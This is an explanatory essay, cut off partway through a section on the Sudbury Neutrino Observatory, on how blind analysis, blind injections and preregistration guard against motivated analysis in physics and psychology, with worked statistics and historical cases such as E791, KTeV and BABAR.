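# Blind analysis, blind injections and preregistration as safeguards against biased analysis

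## How an analyst's expectations get into a result

Blind analysis, blind injection and preregistration protect scientific results from researchers' hopes. Particle physicists use blind analysis, hiding the answer from themselves until they have settled how to calculate it. In a blind injection, used in gravitational-wave astronomy, a few insiders add a fake signal to the data to see whether the search team finds it and judges it correctly. In preregistration, which spread through psychology during the 2010s, researchers publicly record a dated plan before the data exist.

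Blind analysis, blind injections and preregistration all address the same worry. An analysis involves dozens of small decisions, many with no clearly right option, and a researcher who knows which result would be welcome can lean toward it in each one without noticing. This is motivated analysis, in which the result the analyst hopes for or expects influences the choices, knowingly or not. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* starts from a 1932 warning by Frank Dunnington, a physicist who measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, that it is "easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value". The worry applies equally to drug trials and to tests of whether an AI system is dangerous.

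### A coin, a p-value and a faulty camera

Suppose someone tosses a coin 10,000 times to find out whether it is fair. A fair coin would land heads about 5,000 times, but rarely exactly 5,000. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 50 either way, and that typical wobble is the standard error. Say the count comes to 5,100. This is two standard errors above the expected number, so a physicist would call it a two-sigma result: sigma is the distance of a result from the no-effect expectation, in standard errors. The p-value turns the same distance into a probability. It is the chance that a fair coin would give a count at least this far from 5,000, and here it is a little under 5%. (It is not the probability that the coin is fair, though people often read it that way.)

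Psychologists usually call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. At that threshold, 5% of fair coins tested will look biased, which makes them false positives. Particle physicists usually want five sigma before they announce a discovery. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) converts that to about six chances in ten million of a false positive, and traces the convention to physicists' experience with weaker results that did not hold up.

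Now suppose that the coin is fair but the camera counting the tosses logs one tail in every fifty as a head. In 10,000 tosses that adds about 100 false heads, enough to produce the two-sigma result by itself. In a million tosses it adds about 10,000, while the standard error is only 500, so the fair coin appears unfair at 20 sigma. This is a systematic error, which shifts every measurement the same way and does not shrink as data accumulate.

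Real errors can have odd sources that nobody has thought of. Bailey recounts how physicists at LEP, an electron–positron collider, spent years measuring the mass of the Z boson before they discovered that current leaking from nearby electric railway lines was running through the machine's vacuum pipe and disturbing its magnets. Since nobody can list every such error in advance, an experimenter has to search for them and at some point decide to stop.

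### Four ways in

A particle detector records far more events than an analysis needs, so physicists first apply selection rules called cuts, such as keeping only events above a certain energy. Roodman (2003), in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, points out that many cuts work equally well over a wide range of values. The final result still varies across that range, typically by about its statistical error. An analyst who sees the result while choosing the cut can therefore choose among several defensible answers.

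Small biases in an analyst's cuts can add up to an apparent signal. Klein and Roodman consider 2,500 background events and ten cuts, each of which should keep 90% of the events that reach it. About 872 events should survive ($2500 \times 0.9^{10}$), give or take 30. If tuning makes each cut keep 1% more than it should in the region where a signal might appear, the surplus compounds to $1.01^{10} - 1$, or about 10.5%. That is 91 extra events, an apparent signal of roughly three sigma. Klein and Roodman concede that an average bias of 1% per cut is not easy to reach. Oser (2010), in *Blind Analyses*, gives a better idea of what a well-meaning analyst would get. His imaginary graduate student, Igor, also has 2,500 events and ten cuts, but moves each cut only between 0.88 and 0.92, choosing the value that makes the signal strongest. Over 1,000 simulated data sets containing no particle, this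 produced a 1.1-sigma signal on average and raised the chance of a three-sigma result from 0.2% to 4.5%.

Searches for very rare events are more vulnerable to bias, because the analyst can look at events one by one and nearly every event has something unusual about it on close inspection. Oser gives the example of physicists in the 1960s who reported that the mass peak of a particle, the A2 meson, was split in two. They had been discarding whole runs of data in which the split did not appear, and the detector was so complicated that they could always find some fault with a run.

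Expectations also get into a result when an analyst stops looking for errors because the number looks right. In the coin example, an analyst who believes the coin is fair sees 5,100 heads, suspects the equipment and finds the bad camera, while one who believes it is crooked publishes the same count without looking for an error. Klein and Roodman think this stopping bias is probably the most common kind in nuclear and particle physics. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured g, a number that relates the magnetism of electrons to their rotation. Their theory predicted 1, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the right value is about 2. Oser says they knew about stray magnetic fields and other disturbances, but thought these were under control once the answer agreed with the theory. Jeng reports in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* that the American physicist Barnett had independently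 got 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing about Einstein's result he repeated his experiments and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

Psychologists can often choose what to measure and whom to count. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called these choices researcher degrees of freedom, meaning the defensible decisions about data, exclusions, measures and tests that a study leaves open. In about 30 articles they reviewed, researchers used different rules to exclude responses that were "too fast". Some cut the fastest 2.5%, while others cut anything under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, so a researcher could choose the one that gives the expected result.

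To measure the resulting bias, they generated 15,000 samples of random numbers that contained no real effect and analysed them as a flexible but honest researcher might. They started by comparing two groups of 20.

| Liberty taken | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| None: one planned test | 5% |
| Test two related measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
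| Control for gender, or test whether it interacts with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and compare any pair, or all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Each liberty seems minor alone, but together they make a false finding more likely than not. The researchers then took such liberties in a real experiment. They played undergraduates either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and reported that the Beatles song had made its listeners almost a year and a half younger, by date of birth (p = 0.040). Their write-up, in the style of a published paper, was truthful but left out a third song, a long list of other questions, and the fact that they had checked the result after roughly every ten participants. The result also relied on a correction for the age of each participant's father, without which the p-value was 0.33.

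Finally, expectations can bias the published record after the analysis, when researchers decide which results to publish. Oser imagines 200 teams testing 200 useless drugs at a threshold of one in a thousand. There is an 18% chance that at least one drug will appear to work, in which case that team publishes and the rest do not. Selective publication can also favour results that match earlier ones. In *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud*, Schaefer (2007) suspected that measurements of the distance to that small neighbouring galaxy were bunching around a popular value, and suggested that some astronomers with a discordant number might choose not to submit the paper.

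### How this differs from fraud

Unlike a fraudster, who knows that the reported result is not what the work produced, a motivated analyst usually believes the result and can justify every step that led to it. The border between the two is blurry, and the physicist Robert Millikan's work fell on both sides of it. He wrote that his measurement of the electron's charge used every oil drop from 60 consecutive days. Jeng relates that Millikan's notebooks show he excluded some drops because the equipment had plainly failed, others because they failed consistency checks, and a few because the charge came out too far from what he believed. Jeng thinks the last group crosses into fraud, but the reasons form a continuum from obviously sensible to indefensible.

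Looking back at their earlier paper, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) say they never took the doubtful findings in their field for fraud. They and many colleagues readily admitted to dropping measures, conditions or participants until something reached significance. Everyone thought this was wrong the way jaywalking is wrong, they write, until the simulations suggested it was closer to robbing a bank. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices*, argue that such practices are much more common than outright fraud and may do more damage in the long run.

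These safeguards are meant to protect honest analysts from unintentional bias. Klein and Roodman explicitly set deliberate bias aside, and Simmons and colleagues say that their own remedy, full disclosure of methods, will not stop wilful deception.

### Evidence that it happens

About 70% of the psychologists surveyed by John and her colleagues admitted that they had decided when to stop collecting data by looking at the results so far. Simmons and colleagues calculate that a researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests for an effect each time one more is added to each group, and gives up at 50 per group will find a nonexistent effect 22% of the time.

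Physicists have had to look for indirect evidence of bias. If experimenters steer their results towards the accepted value, new measurements should agree better with earlier ones than with the truth. The best place to check is the Particle Data Group, an international collaboration that compiles and averages measurements of particle properties. Its *History plots* (2020) show how its values for a dozen of these properties have changed over the decades. Klein and Roodman examined the individual measurements of four quantities: the neutron's lifetime, the lifetime of a short-lived kaon, the mass of the lambda particle, and a ratio that governs neutron decay.

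Klein and Roodman used chi-squared, a standard measure of scatter. To calculate it, one divides each measurement's distance from a reference value by the measurement's stated error, squares the result, and adds up the squares. If the stated errors and the reference value are right, the total should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of measurements. The total was 131.2 for 83 degrees of freedom around the average published before each measurement, and 249.7 for about 82 around the value accepted in 2004. The measurements were therefore closer to what people believed at the time. But they were further from both than their stated errors would predict, and they call the effect "not striking". Klein and Roodman also acknowledge selecting the four cases, and note that an undiscovered flaw in a shared technique would produce the same pattern without any influence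 from expectations.

In the 1980 edition of its review, as Jeng quotes it, the Particle Data Group found "a germ of truth" in the old joke about the experimenter who fights the systematic errors until the answer is "right" and then publishes. Its *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) acknowledges some large jumps in measured values but describes most of the histories as "a dull progression toward greater precision", quite consistent with their first data points.

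Roodman's example shows a different sign of bias, results that agree too well. Fourteen measurements of the ratio between the lifetimes of the charged and neutral B mesons (particles containing a bottom quark) had a chi-squared of only 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. A typical measurement was therefore about 0.6 of its stated error from the average, rather than the expected one. Scatter this small occurs by chance 1.5% of the time.

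The tidiness of the B-meson results is less suspicious than it sounds. Roodman draws no negative conclusion about any single result, and the B mesons are an example selected from many. Bailey took 864 particle-physics quantities from the Group's compilations, and around thirteen of them would look as tidy even if all their errors were perfectly stated. Experimenters who cautiously overstate their errors would produce the same tidiness. Klein and Roodman's second example, a fit to solar-neutrino data with a chi-squared of 70.2 for 81 degrees of freedom, is weaker still, because chance alone would produce a fit at least that good about one time in five.

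Measurements that agree too closely are the exception. Bailey compared 41,000 measurements from physics, medicine and laboratory science in pairs. Two measurements of the same thing should differ by more than five sigma about six times in ten million. In particle physics 2.4% of pairs did, and in medicine 2.0%, so undetected systematic errors are widespread. The highest rate, 12%, came from comparisons in which many laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or each other's answers. We would expect a higher rate there if knowing the expected answer pulls results together, but commercial food-testing laboratories are very different from particle experiments, and the gap could easily have other causes.

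In the most direct test so far, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers in 71 teams who first stated their views on immigration policy and then used the same data to estimate whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. Their working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that the teams' 1,253 statistical models gave answers from strongly negative to strongly positive, and that the answers leaned towards the teams' own views. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the numbers but found that the lean depends on a coding error, which had in effect removed 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, the best direct test of motivated analysis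 went wrong because of an unnoticed choice that happened to favour what Borjas and Breznau expected. Separately, the wide spread of answers from one data set shows how much room analysts have to steer a result, whether or not these teams did.

### When the three safeguards act

Preregistration is a dated public record of hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, made before anyone collects or sees the data. In a blind analysis, the analysts complete and fix their analysis while the quantity or events of interest stay hidden from them. The blinding lasts from the arrival of the data until unblinding, when the analysts reveal the result. A blind injection is a false signal that someone may secretly add to real data to test whether a team finds it and judges it correctly. The test runs during the search and ends when the team commits to a verdict.

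## Why a stricter threshold does not do the same job

A stricter threshold makes chance less likely to produce a false result, but it does little about some of the other ways a team can come to report one. Letting researchers analyse their data however they like, and believing only very strong results, seems simpler than preregistration, blinding and planted signals, which all take work. Particle physicists already ask for five sigma, and noise alone produces an excess that large about three times in ten million. (Bailey's figure of six in ten million also counts deficits of the same size.)

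### The weight of a report

Someone outside a research team rarely works through the data, and mostly learns that the team has reported an effect. That news is informative only if teams report real effects more often than imaginary ones, so the natural measure of its weight is a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{effect})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{no effect})} \approx \frac{\text{power}}{\alpha + e}$$

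Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. The threshold's false-positive rate, $\alpha$, is the chance that noise alone crosses the threshold. The last term, $e$, is the chance that the team reports a nonexistent effect for any other reason, such as tuned cuts, a faulty camera or a mistake in the code. Multiplying the ratio by the odds that the effect was real before the study gives the odds after a positive report. If one hypothesis in eleven is true, the odds before the study are 1 to 10. A study with power of 0.8, a threshold of 0.05 and no other errors has a ratio of 16, so a positive report raises the odds to 16 to 10, or a 62% chance that the effect is real.

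Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave $e$ its own place in this arithmetic. He called it bias, and defined it as the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a finding but end up reported as one anyway. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature*, a critique of his paper, worked out the exact ratio that his model implies:

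$$\frac{\text{power} + e\,(1 - \text{power})}{\alpha + e\,(1 - \alpha)}$$

The extra term on top is there because a biased team may also report a real effect that its honest test missed. With power of 0.8, a threshold of 0.05 and $e$ of 0.10, the exact ratio is 5.7 and the simpler formula gives 5.3, so the simpler one will do for most purposes. It gives these values at a power of 0.8:

| Threshold | $e = 0$ | $e = 0.01$ | $e = 0.10$ |
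|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 16 | 13 | 5.3 |
| p < 0.005 | 160 | 53 | 7.6 |
| Five sigma | 2.8 million | 80 | 8 |

In the right-hand column, moving from 0.05 to five sigma makes a false positive from noise about 170,000 times rarer, but the ratio rises only from 5.3 to 8. Keeping the 0.05 threshold and cutting $e$ to 0.01 would raise the ratio from 5.3 to 13. At five sigma, $\alpha$ is so small that the ratio is effectively power divided by $e$, so only a lower $e$ can improve it much, and cutting $e$ to 0.01 raises it to 80.

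Goodman and Greenland point out that with $e$ at 0.30 and power at 0.95, no threshold can lift the ratio above 3.2. They meant this as a criticism of the model, which implies that hardly any study could convince anyone of anything surprising. Ioannidis (2007) replied that this ceiling is the useful part. Even with perfect power and no chance errors, a finding is more likely true than false only if $e$ is smaller than the prior odds that the effect is real. If those odds are 1 to 10 and $e$ is 0.10, a positive finding from the best possible study is as likely to be false as true.

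The table also overstates the benefit of stricter thresholds, because it holds power at 0.8 for every threshold. A study has 80% power at p < 0.05 when the effect is about 2.8 standard errors in size, and only 1.4% of such studies would reach five sigma. With $e$ at 0.10, the exact formula then gives a ratio of about 1.1. A report would carry almost no information, because teams would report real and imaginary effects at nearly the same rate, mostly through error. To keep the power at 0.8, the team would need more than four times as much data.

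### Is one number for error reasonable?

Nobody has measured $e$. Ioannidis assumed values of 0.10 for large, well-run clinical trials and up to 0.80 for exploratory research with massive testing. Goodman and Greenland also object that he grouped together practices that do very different amounts of damage. They imagine a heart drug that has no clear effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a strong one on heart function (p = 0.001). One team reports both results and emphasizes the second. Another omits the result on deaths. A third manipulates the data until the drug appears to prevent deaths. The model counts all three as bias, yet a reader of the first paper can still judge both claims correctly.

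Their other objection is that the formula treats every result with p below 0.05 alike, although papers usually report the p-value itself. For a study with 80% power, a p-value of exactly 0.001 multiplies the odds by 99, and smaller p-values multiply them by more, without limit.

That would be decisive if noise were the only alternative to a real effect, but the result could also come from an error, which a p-value does not account for. Once the p-value has fallen to one in a million, the remaining explanations are a real effect and an error, and the strength of the evidence depends on how often errors produce p-values that small. If they rarely do, a tiny p-value is strong evidence and a stricter threshold shrinks $e$ along with $\alpha$. If errors produce extreme results about as easily as marginal ones, a stricter threshold leaves $e$ unchanged. Both cases occur, depending on the type of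 error.

### Picking the best of many analyses

Crane (2017), in *Why "Redefining Statistical Significance" Will Not Improve Reproducibility*, argues that changing the threshold leaves $e$ mostly unchanged, because researchers aim at whatever threshold is in force. Someone who tried alternative analyses until they reached p = 0.045 under a 0.05 rule would keep trying under the 0.005 rule that 72 researchers had just proposed. Crane assumes that one hypothesis in eleven is true and that power is 0.8. If nobody selects among analyses, the stricter rule cuts the share of significant results that are false from 38% to 6%. If selection produces 15% of all p-values, that share falls only from 75% to 71%.

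Crane took the 15% from the top of a 5% to 15% range that fits a large psychology replication project in which 36 of 97 findings replicated. His bigger assumption is that everyone who got below 0.05 through selection would also get below 0.005. He acknowledges that nobody can estimate this from data gathered under the 0.05 threshold, and he also shows results for other values.

The assumption is too pessimistic for plain repeated testing. A team that runs 20 independent tests on noise and reports the best one gets a false positive 64% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, 9.5% of the time at 0.005, and about six times in a million at five sigma. To keep a 64% chance of a false positive, the team would need about 205 tests at 0.005 and about 3.6 million at five sigma. Most researchers run out of defensible analyses or give up well before that.

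Fitzpatrick, Gorman and Trombatore (2024), in *Impact of redefining statistical significance on P-hacking and false positive rates*, simulated this with 2,000 artificial researchers who publish only positive results and copy the habits of whoever publishes most. In runs where 80% of the hypotheses were false, about nine in ten published findings were false at the 0.05 threshold. At 0.005 the figure was typically near 54%, almost the same as when each researcher ran a single honest test at 0.05. The simulated researchers kept selecting results, but this took more effort and they published less. This is good evidence against Crane, but Fitzpatrick and colleagues concede that the simulation covers only repeated tests on newly generated data. The simulated researchers cannot choose a statistical method after seeing the data or drop inconvenient participants.

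Selection also raises power, the top of the ratio, since a team that tries many analyses is more likely to find a real effect too. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives an illustrative case in which selection doubles both the false-positive rate, from 5% to 10%, and the power, from 0.20 to 0.40, so the ratio stays at 4. The two increases offset each other only when studies are weak and selection is mild. When Simmons and colleagues simulated the four liberties together, they got false positives 60.7% of the time. At that rate, even a team certain to report every real effect would have a ratio of only 1.6.

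A strict threshold has an advantage over any correction for multiple tests because it doesn't require knowing how many analyses there were. Lyons (2023), in *Five sigma revisited*, tells of an archaeologist who noticed that two stones at Stonehenge pointed at a particular ancient monument in France, and calculated that this was very unlikely to be an accident. But the chance that some pair of stones points at some ancient monument somewhere in the world is above 50%. The archaeologist ran only one calculation, but he would have made other comparisons had the stones pointed elsewhere.

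Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, and it is largely why they settled on five sigma. According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026), the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated in 1968 that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A bump is a local excess in a graph that might indicate a new particle. Noise produces a four-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries, so he expected several false ones every year. At five sigma, noise would produce one about every 35 years.

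Physicists can now correct for the many places where a single analysis might have found a bump. When the ATLAS experiment at CERN announced the Higgs boson, its signal was 5.9 sigma at the mass where it appeared, and 5.1 sigma after allowing for every other mass in the search. Nobody formally corrects for all the other searches at the same laboratory. Grosso and colleagues say the five-sigma convention implicitly accounts for those searches, and they would like physicists to apply it after correcting for the single analysis instead of before.

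### Errors that grow with the data

Picking the most favorable of several noisy results shifts the reported value by an amount comparable to its standard error, however much data the team has, but a systematic error grows relative to the standard error as data accumulate. The faulty camera from the coin example, which logs one tail in fifty as a head, adds about 225 false heads in 22,500 tosses. The standard error is 75 heads, so the bias is three standard errors and a fair coin will look biased at five sigma about 2.3% of the time. With four times as many tosses, the camera adds about 900 false heads against a standard error of 150, and a fair coin will look biased at five sigma about 84% of the time.

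| Chance of a false positive | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | Five sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One honest test | 5% | 0.5% | 3 in 10 million |
| Best of 20 independent tests | 64% | 9.5% | 6 in a million |
| Bias of three standard errors | 85% | 58% | 2.3% |
| The same bias, four times the data | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 84% |

Something like this happened at CDF, an experiment at the Tevatron collider near Chicago. An article on the website Science 2.0 describes a bump in its data on jets (sprays of particles) that rose from 3.2 sigma to well above four after the team added 70% more collisions. The significance of an error of constant size should grow by the square root of 1.7, or about 1.3, which takes 3.2 to 4.2. The significance of a new particle would have grown by the same factor, so collecting more data could not tell the two apart.

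Bailey's comparison of published measurements shows how slowly real errors become rarer as they get larger. In particle physics, 7.5% of pairs of measurements of the same quantity differ by more than three sigma, 2.4% by more than five and 0.4% by more than ten. Raising the threshold from three sigma to five therefore removes about two-thirds of the disagreements. If the stated errors were right and the disagreements were due only to chance, it would remove all but one in nearly 5,000. These are disagreements between measurements, not false discoveries, so they do not measure $e$ directly. But they suggest that, in physics at least, treating $e$ as roughly constant is more accurate than expecting it to vanish along with $\alpha$.

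Physicists set the threshold at five sigma partly to allow for mistakes in modelling the detector. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls this "crude protection", and how well it works depends on the size of the mistake. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, gives the example of a five-sigma result whose uncertainty is mostly systematic. If the team has underestimated that uncertainty by a factor of two, the result is really 2.5 sigma, and noise would produce it about 20,000 times more often than the team believes.

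A systematic error that nobody has thought of can be any size. In 2022 CDF reported a mass for the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force, seven sigma away from the theoretical prediction. A later ATLAS measurement disagreed with CDF's. LHCb, another CERN experiment, saw a series of anomalies in the decays of B mesons. One of the best known largely disappeared in December 2022, when the team found that it had overlooked a source of background events. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) argues that raising the threshold stops being useful well before five sigma. If the team has properly allowed for the look-elsewhere effect, then by about three sigma the remaining doubt is whether the unusual result is new physics or an uncontrolled error, and a larger sigma does not settle that.

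Some forms of selection, such as the discarding of runs in the case of the split A2 meson, also produce a false significance that grows with the data. Demortier, in *Examples of discovery and non-discovery claims and non-claims*, quotes the physicist Lindenbaum, who blamed "overzealous searching for the effect" for "inadvertent data selection". In an extreme version, a team has 80 runs of pure noise and finds a reason to discard every run that points the wrong way. About 40 runs survive, on average 0.8 standard errors in the desired direction, and combining them gives $0.8 \times \sqrt{40}$, or about five sigma. With 320 runs, the same habit gives about ten sigma. The team makes one small biased decision per run rather than trying millions of analyses, and those decisions add up as the camera's miscounts do.

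### Threshold or procedure

A strict threshold is therefore a good remedy for noise and for picking the best of a limited number of analyses, including analyses that nobody counted. But it requires more data. A collider can often run for longer, whereas a psychologist looking for a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups needs about 63 people per group for 80% power at p < 0.05, and about 273 at five sigma. Preregistration addresses the problem of picking the best analysis by reducing the number of analyses to one. It needs no extra participants, which partly explains why psychologists adopted it.

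Preventing analysts from tuning cuts, discarding runs or stopping their checks when the number looks right requires a procedure. Lyons recommends blind analysis in the article where he explains five sigma, because an analyst who cannot see the result cannot adjust the selections to make it more significant.

Neither remedy repairs the camera. Klein and Roodman warn that blind analysis solves "one and only one problem", the experimenter's own influence, and that it does not remove faults in the instrument or the method. Those faults require calibration, or a different team with different equipment. Blinding may help indirectly, since people who do not know whether their answer is the expected one have no reason to stop looking for faults early. Still, blinding cannot guarantee the drop in $e$ from 0.10 to 0.01 in the first table. If half of the 0.10 comes from equipment and code, even perfect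 blinding leaves $e$ at 0.05, and the ratio at five sigma rises only from 8 to 16.

Physicists use both blind analysis and a strict threshold because each is more useful when the other is in place. Going from 0.05 to five sigma multiplies the ratio by 1.5 when $e$ is 0.10, and by six when $e$ is 0.01. In his 2013 paper, Lyons complains that a uniform five sigma threshold is too blunt. He suggests three sigma for a process that theory already predicts, seven for gravitational waves, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light, which the OPERA experiment had briefly seemed to find. He would much rather handle uncertain systematic errors with a procedure than with a higher threshold for everyone. One procedure, which he credits to his colleague Bob Cousins, is to calculate how much larger the systematic errors would have to be to reduce a result to five sigma, and then ask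 whether errors of that size are plausible.

Physicists have had both approaches since the 1960s. Grosso and colleagues recount that while Rosenfeld was telling theorists to wait for nearly five sigma, his colleague Lynch had written a program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real graph among a hundred simulated ones that contained no particle. Its first user judged two simulated graphs significant and dismissed all the others, including his real graph.

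## Blind analysis in physics

In the early 1930s, more than thirty years before Lynch wrote GAME, Frank Dunnington blinded his own measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. The result was proportional to the angle between the electron source and the detector in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to make that angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and left it unmeasured. He could then take data, work out corrections and look for errors as usual without knowing whether he was getting closer to the accepted value. According to Roodman, Dunnington measured the angle accurately only when he was ready to publish.

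Physicists at Irvine, California, used blind analysis in the 1980s when they tested whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance. They compared the pull of a 43-gram mass 5 centimetres away with that of two 7.3-kilogram masses 105 centimetres away, arranged so that the effects would almost cancel if Newton was right. They were looking for departures as small as one part in 10,000, but they knew the 43-gram mass only to 1%, while someone outside the team held the exact figure. According to Klein and Roodman, the team worried about "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer began to look right.

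### What the analysts cannot see

In a blind analysis, physicists hide only the information that would reveal the result until they have settled every choice about the analysis. Klein and Roodman stress that the aim is to keep the results from influencing the analysis, and that nobody has to stop looking at the data. In MiniBooNE, a neutrino experiment, physicists could examine the basic properties of every event and every electronic channel.

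The name "blind analysis" suggests a double-blind medical trial, but such trials solve a different problem. Roodman traces the medical method to a 1948 study of antibiotics for tuberculosis. Neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, because a patient who knows may feel better and a doctor who knows may treat her differently. Klein and Roodman illustrate the danger of such knowledge with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to add. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged for nobody in the room to know both numbers, and Hans could no longer answer. He had been reading unconscious cues from the people watching him.

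In physics, only the analysts need blinding, because muons and kaons, unlike patients, do not respond to cues. Blind analysis is also independent of the double-blinding used in clinical trials. After a perfect double-blind trial, a statistician can still learn which group took the drug and then try ten outcome measures until one shows an effect.

A team can hold out data by developing its cuts on a small sample, freezing them and applying them to the rest. Klein and Roodman count this as a blind method because most of the data stay hidden, but they say that by itself it prevents only the tuning of cuts to noise. The team still sees an answer from its sample and can stop looking for errors when that answer seems right.

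Whether the tuning sample stays in the final result also matters. Suppose Igor, Oser's imaginary graduate student, tunes his cuts on a fraction $f$ of the data and produces his usual false 1.1-sigma signal there. If he keeps the sample, the false signal shrinks to $1.1\sqrt{f}$ sigma in the final result, which is about 0.35 sigma for a 10% sample and 0.6 sigma for a 30% sample. If he discards the sample, he removes the false signal but loses that share of his data. Klein and Roodman recommend discarding any sample larger than about 30%. MiniBooNE tuned on only 0.5% of its data. LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, used 10% in an early search for bursts of waves and left that part out of the final results.

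### A box around the signal

Blind analysis in its modern form began around 1990 with E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory that searched for the decay of a long-lived neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. The Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, gave no reason to expect this decay, so finding it would have been a major discovery.

For each muon and electron that appeared together, the physicists calculated the mass of the single particle that could have produced the pair, and the pair's sideways momentum relative to the kaon beam. If a kaon had turned into just these two particles, the calculated mass would equal the kaon's mass and the sideways momentum would be close to zero. Real signals would therefore cluster in one small region of a graph of the two quantities. The team drew a box around that region and did not look at the data inside it.

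The team could choose its cuts without opening the box. Simulations showed what share of real decays would land inside it. Most of the fakes came from a common decay in which a kaon produces a pion, an electron and a neutrino, and the pion then turns into a muon in flight. The resulting muon-electron pairs usually had too little mass to fall inside the box. The team tuned its cuts on events with large sideways momentum, fixed them, and only then opened the box. It was empty, so they published an upper limit on how often the decay they were looking for can happen.

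E791 could have detected the decay if it happened once in 100 billion kaon decays, so a single event in the box would have mattered. With no background, finding zero events rules out an expected number above 2.3 at 90% confidence, because an average of 2.3 would still give zero one time in ten. Finding one event raises the limit to 3.9. If an analyst can see one borderline event and finds a reason to reject it, the limit will therefore be about 40% tighter than it should be. An analyst who finds a reason to keep the event may announce a discovery.

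A team can use a hidden box only if it knows where the signal would appear and can estimate the background there without looking. Klein and Roodman advise making the box somewhat larger than necessary, because the team can shrink it later without bias but cannot enlarge it.

Tuning cuts on the events outside the box still introduces a smaller bias, because cuts chosen to remove those particular events will make the background look lower than it is. E787, which looked for another rare kaon decay, dealt with this by developing its background cuts on one third of the events outside its box and measuring the background on the other two thirds.

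### An unknown number added to the answer

A precision measurement usually involves millions of events that the analysts must study closely, so a box would hide too much. Instead they can hide the number at the end. The KTeV experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, did this when it measured $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$, a quantity that describes one way in which neutral kaons violate CP symmetry, a symmetry between matter and antimatter. The team compared how often long-lived and short-lived kaons ($K_L$ and $K_S$) decay into neutral and charged pions:

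$$\frac{\Gamma(K_L\to\pi^0\pi^0)\,/\,\Gamma(K_S\to\pi^0\pi^0)}{\Gamma(K_L\to\pi^+\pi^-)\,/\,\Gamma(K_S\to\pi^+\pi^-)} = 1 - 6\,\mathrm{Re}(\varepsilon'/\varepsilon)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the rate of each decay. Theorists expected $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$ to be between a few ten-thousandths and about 15 ten-thousandths, which would move the ratio away from 1 by less than 1%. The team had to use simulations to correct its ratio of long-lived to short-lived kaons by about 10%, and to get that correction right to one part in a thousand. Two earlier experiments also disagreed with each other by about 2.5 sigma. If the team had been able to see its answer, it could have adjusted its many corrections to bring the answer closer to one of the earlier results.

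KTeV's fitting program therefore never displayed the answer. It displayed

$$(\varepsilon'/\varepsilon)_{\text{hidden}} = \pm 1 \times \varepsilon'/\varepsilon + C$$

where a random-number generator had secretly picked both the sign and the constant $C$. Suppose, in units of $10^{-4}$, that the true answer is 20, the sign is negative and $C$ is −45. The screen shows −65. If a better background estimate raises the answer to 22, the screen shows −67. The physicists learn that the correction matters and by how much, but not whether it raised or lowered the answer.

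The constant $C$ has to be drawn from a wide distribution. KTeV used a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 in these units. Ignoring the unknown sign, an analyst whose own opinion of the answer is a bell curve with a width of 10 could narrow it only to 9.9 after seeing the blinded result. If the distribution of $C$ also had a width of 10, she could narrow her opinion to 7.1, so the blinding would be much weaker.

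The KTeV physicists removed the secret sign early because they could not evaluate all their systematic errors without knowing which way the result moved. They kept the hidden constant until a week before they announced the result.

An offset does not help if the answer is visible in a graph. BABAR, an experiment at Stanford, compared the decay times of B mesons and their antiparticles, and a rough plot of the two would have shown the CP violation it was trying to measure. The team flipped one of the two distributions left to right and shifted the zero point by a secret amount, so that the plots overlapped. They also could not draw the fitted curve over the data, since a smooth curve would reveal the asymmetry, so they judged the fit from the differences between the curve and the data. By the third published result they had a simpler method, which was to plot the two kinds of meson together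 so that the asymmetry cancelled.

### Spoiling the count

An offset in a fitting program cannot blind a measurement whose result is a count of events, because the analysts can count the events themselves. The team at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO), a tank of heavy water in a Canadian mine, faced this problem when it measured the flow of neutrinos from the Sun for a second time. Some solar neutrinos free a neutron in the water, and the number of these neutrons gives the flow. The team wanted the second measurement to be independent of the first, which it had already published.

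The SNO team changed the count in two ways. First, they let into the data an unknown number of neutrons that cosmic-ray muons had freed in the tank, which look nearly identical to the neutrons from solar neutrinos. SNO normally removed the muon-made neutrons by discarding everything in the 20 seconds after a muon, but for the blind analysis the team left a short gap in this rule, with a secret position and width. Second, they removed a secret share of all events, between 20% and 40%.

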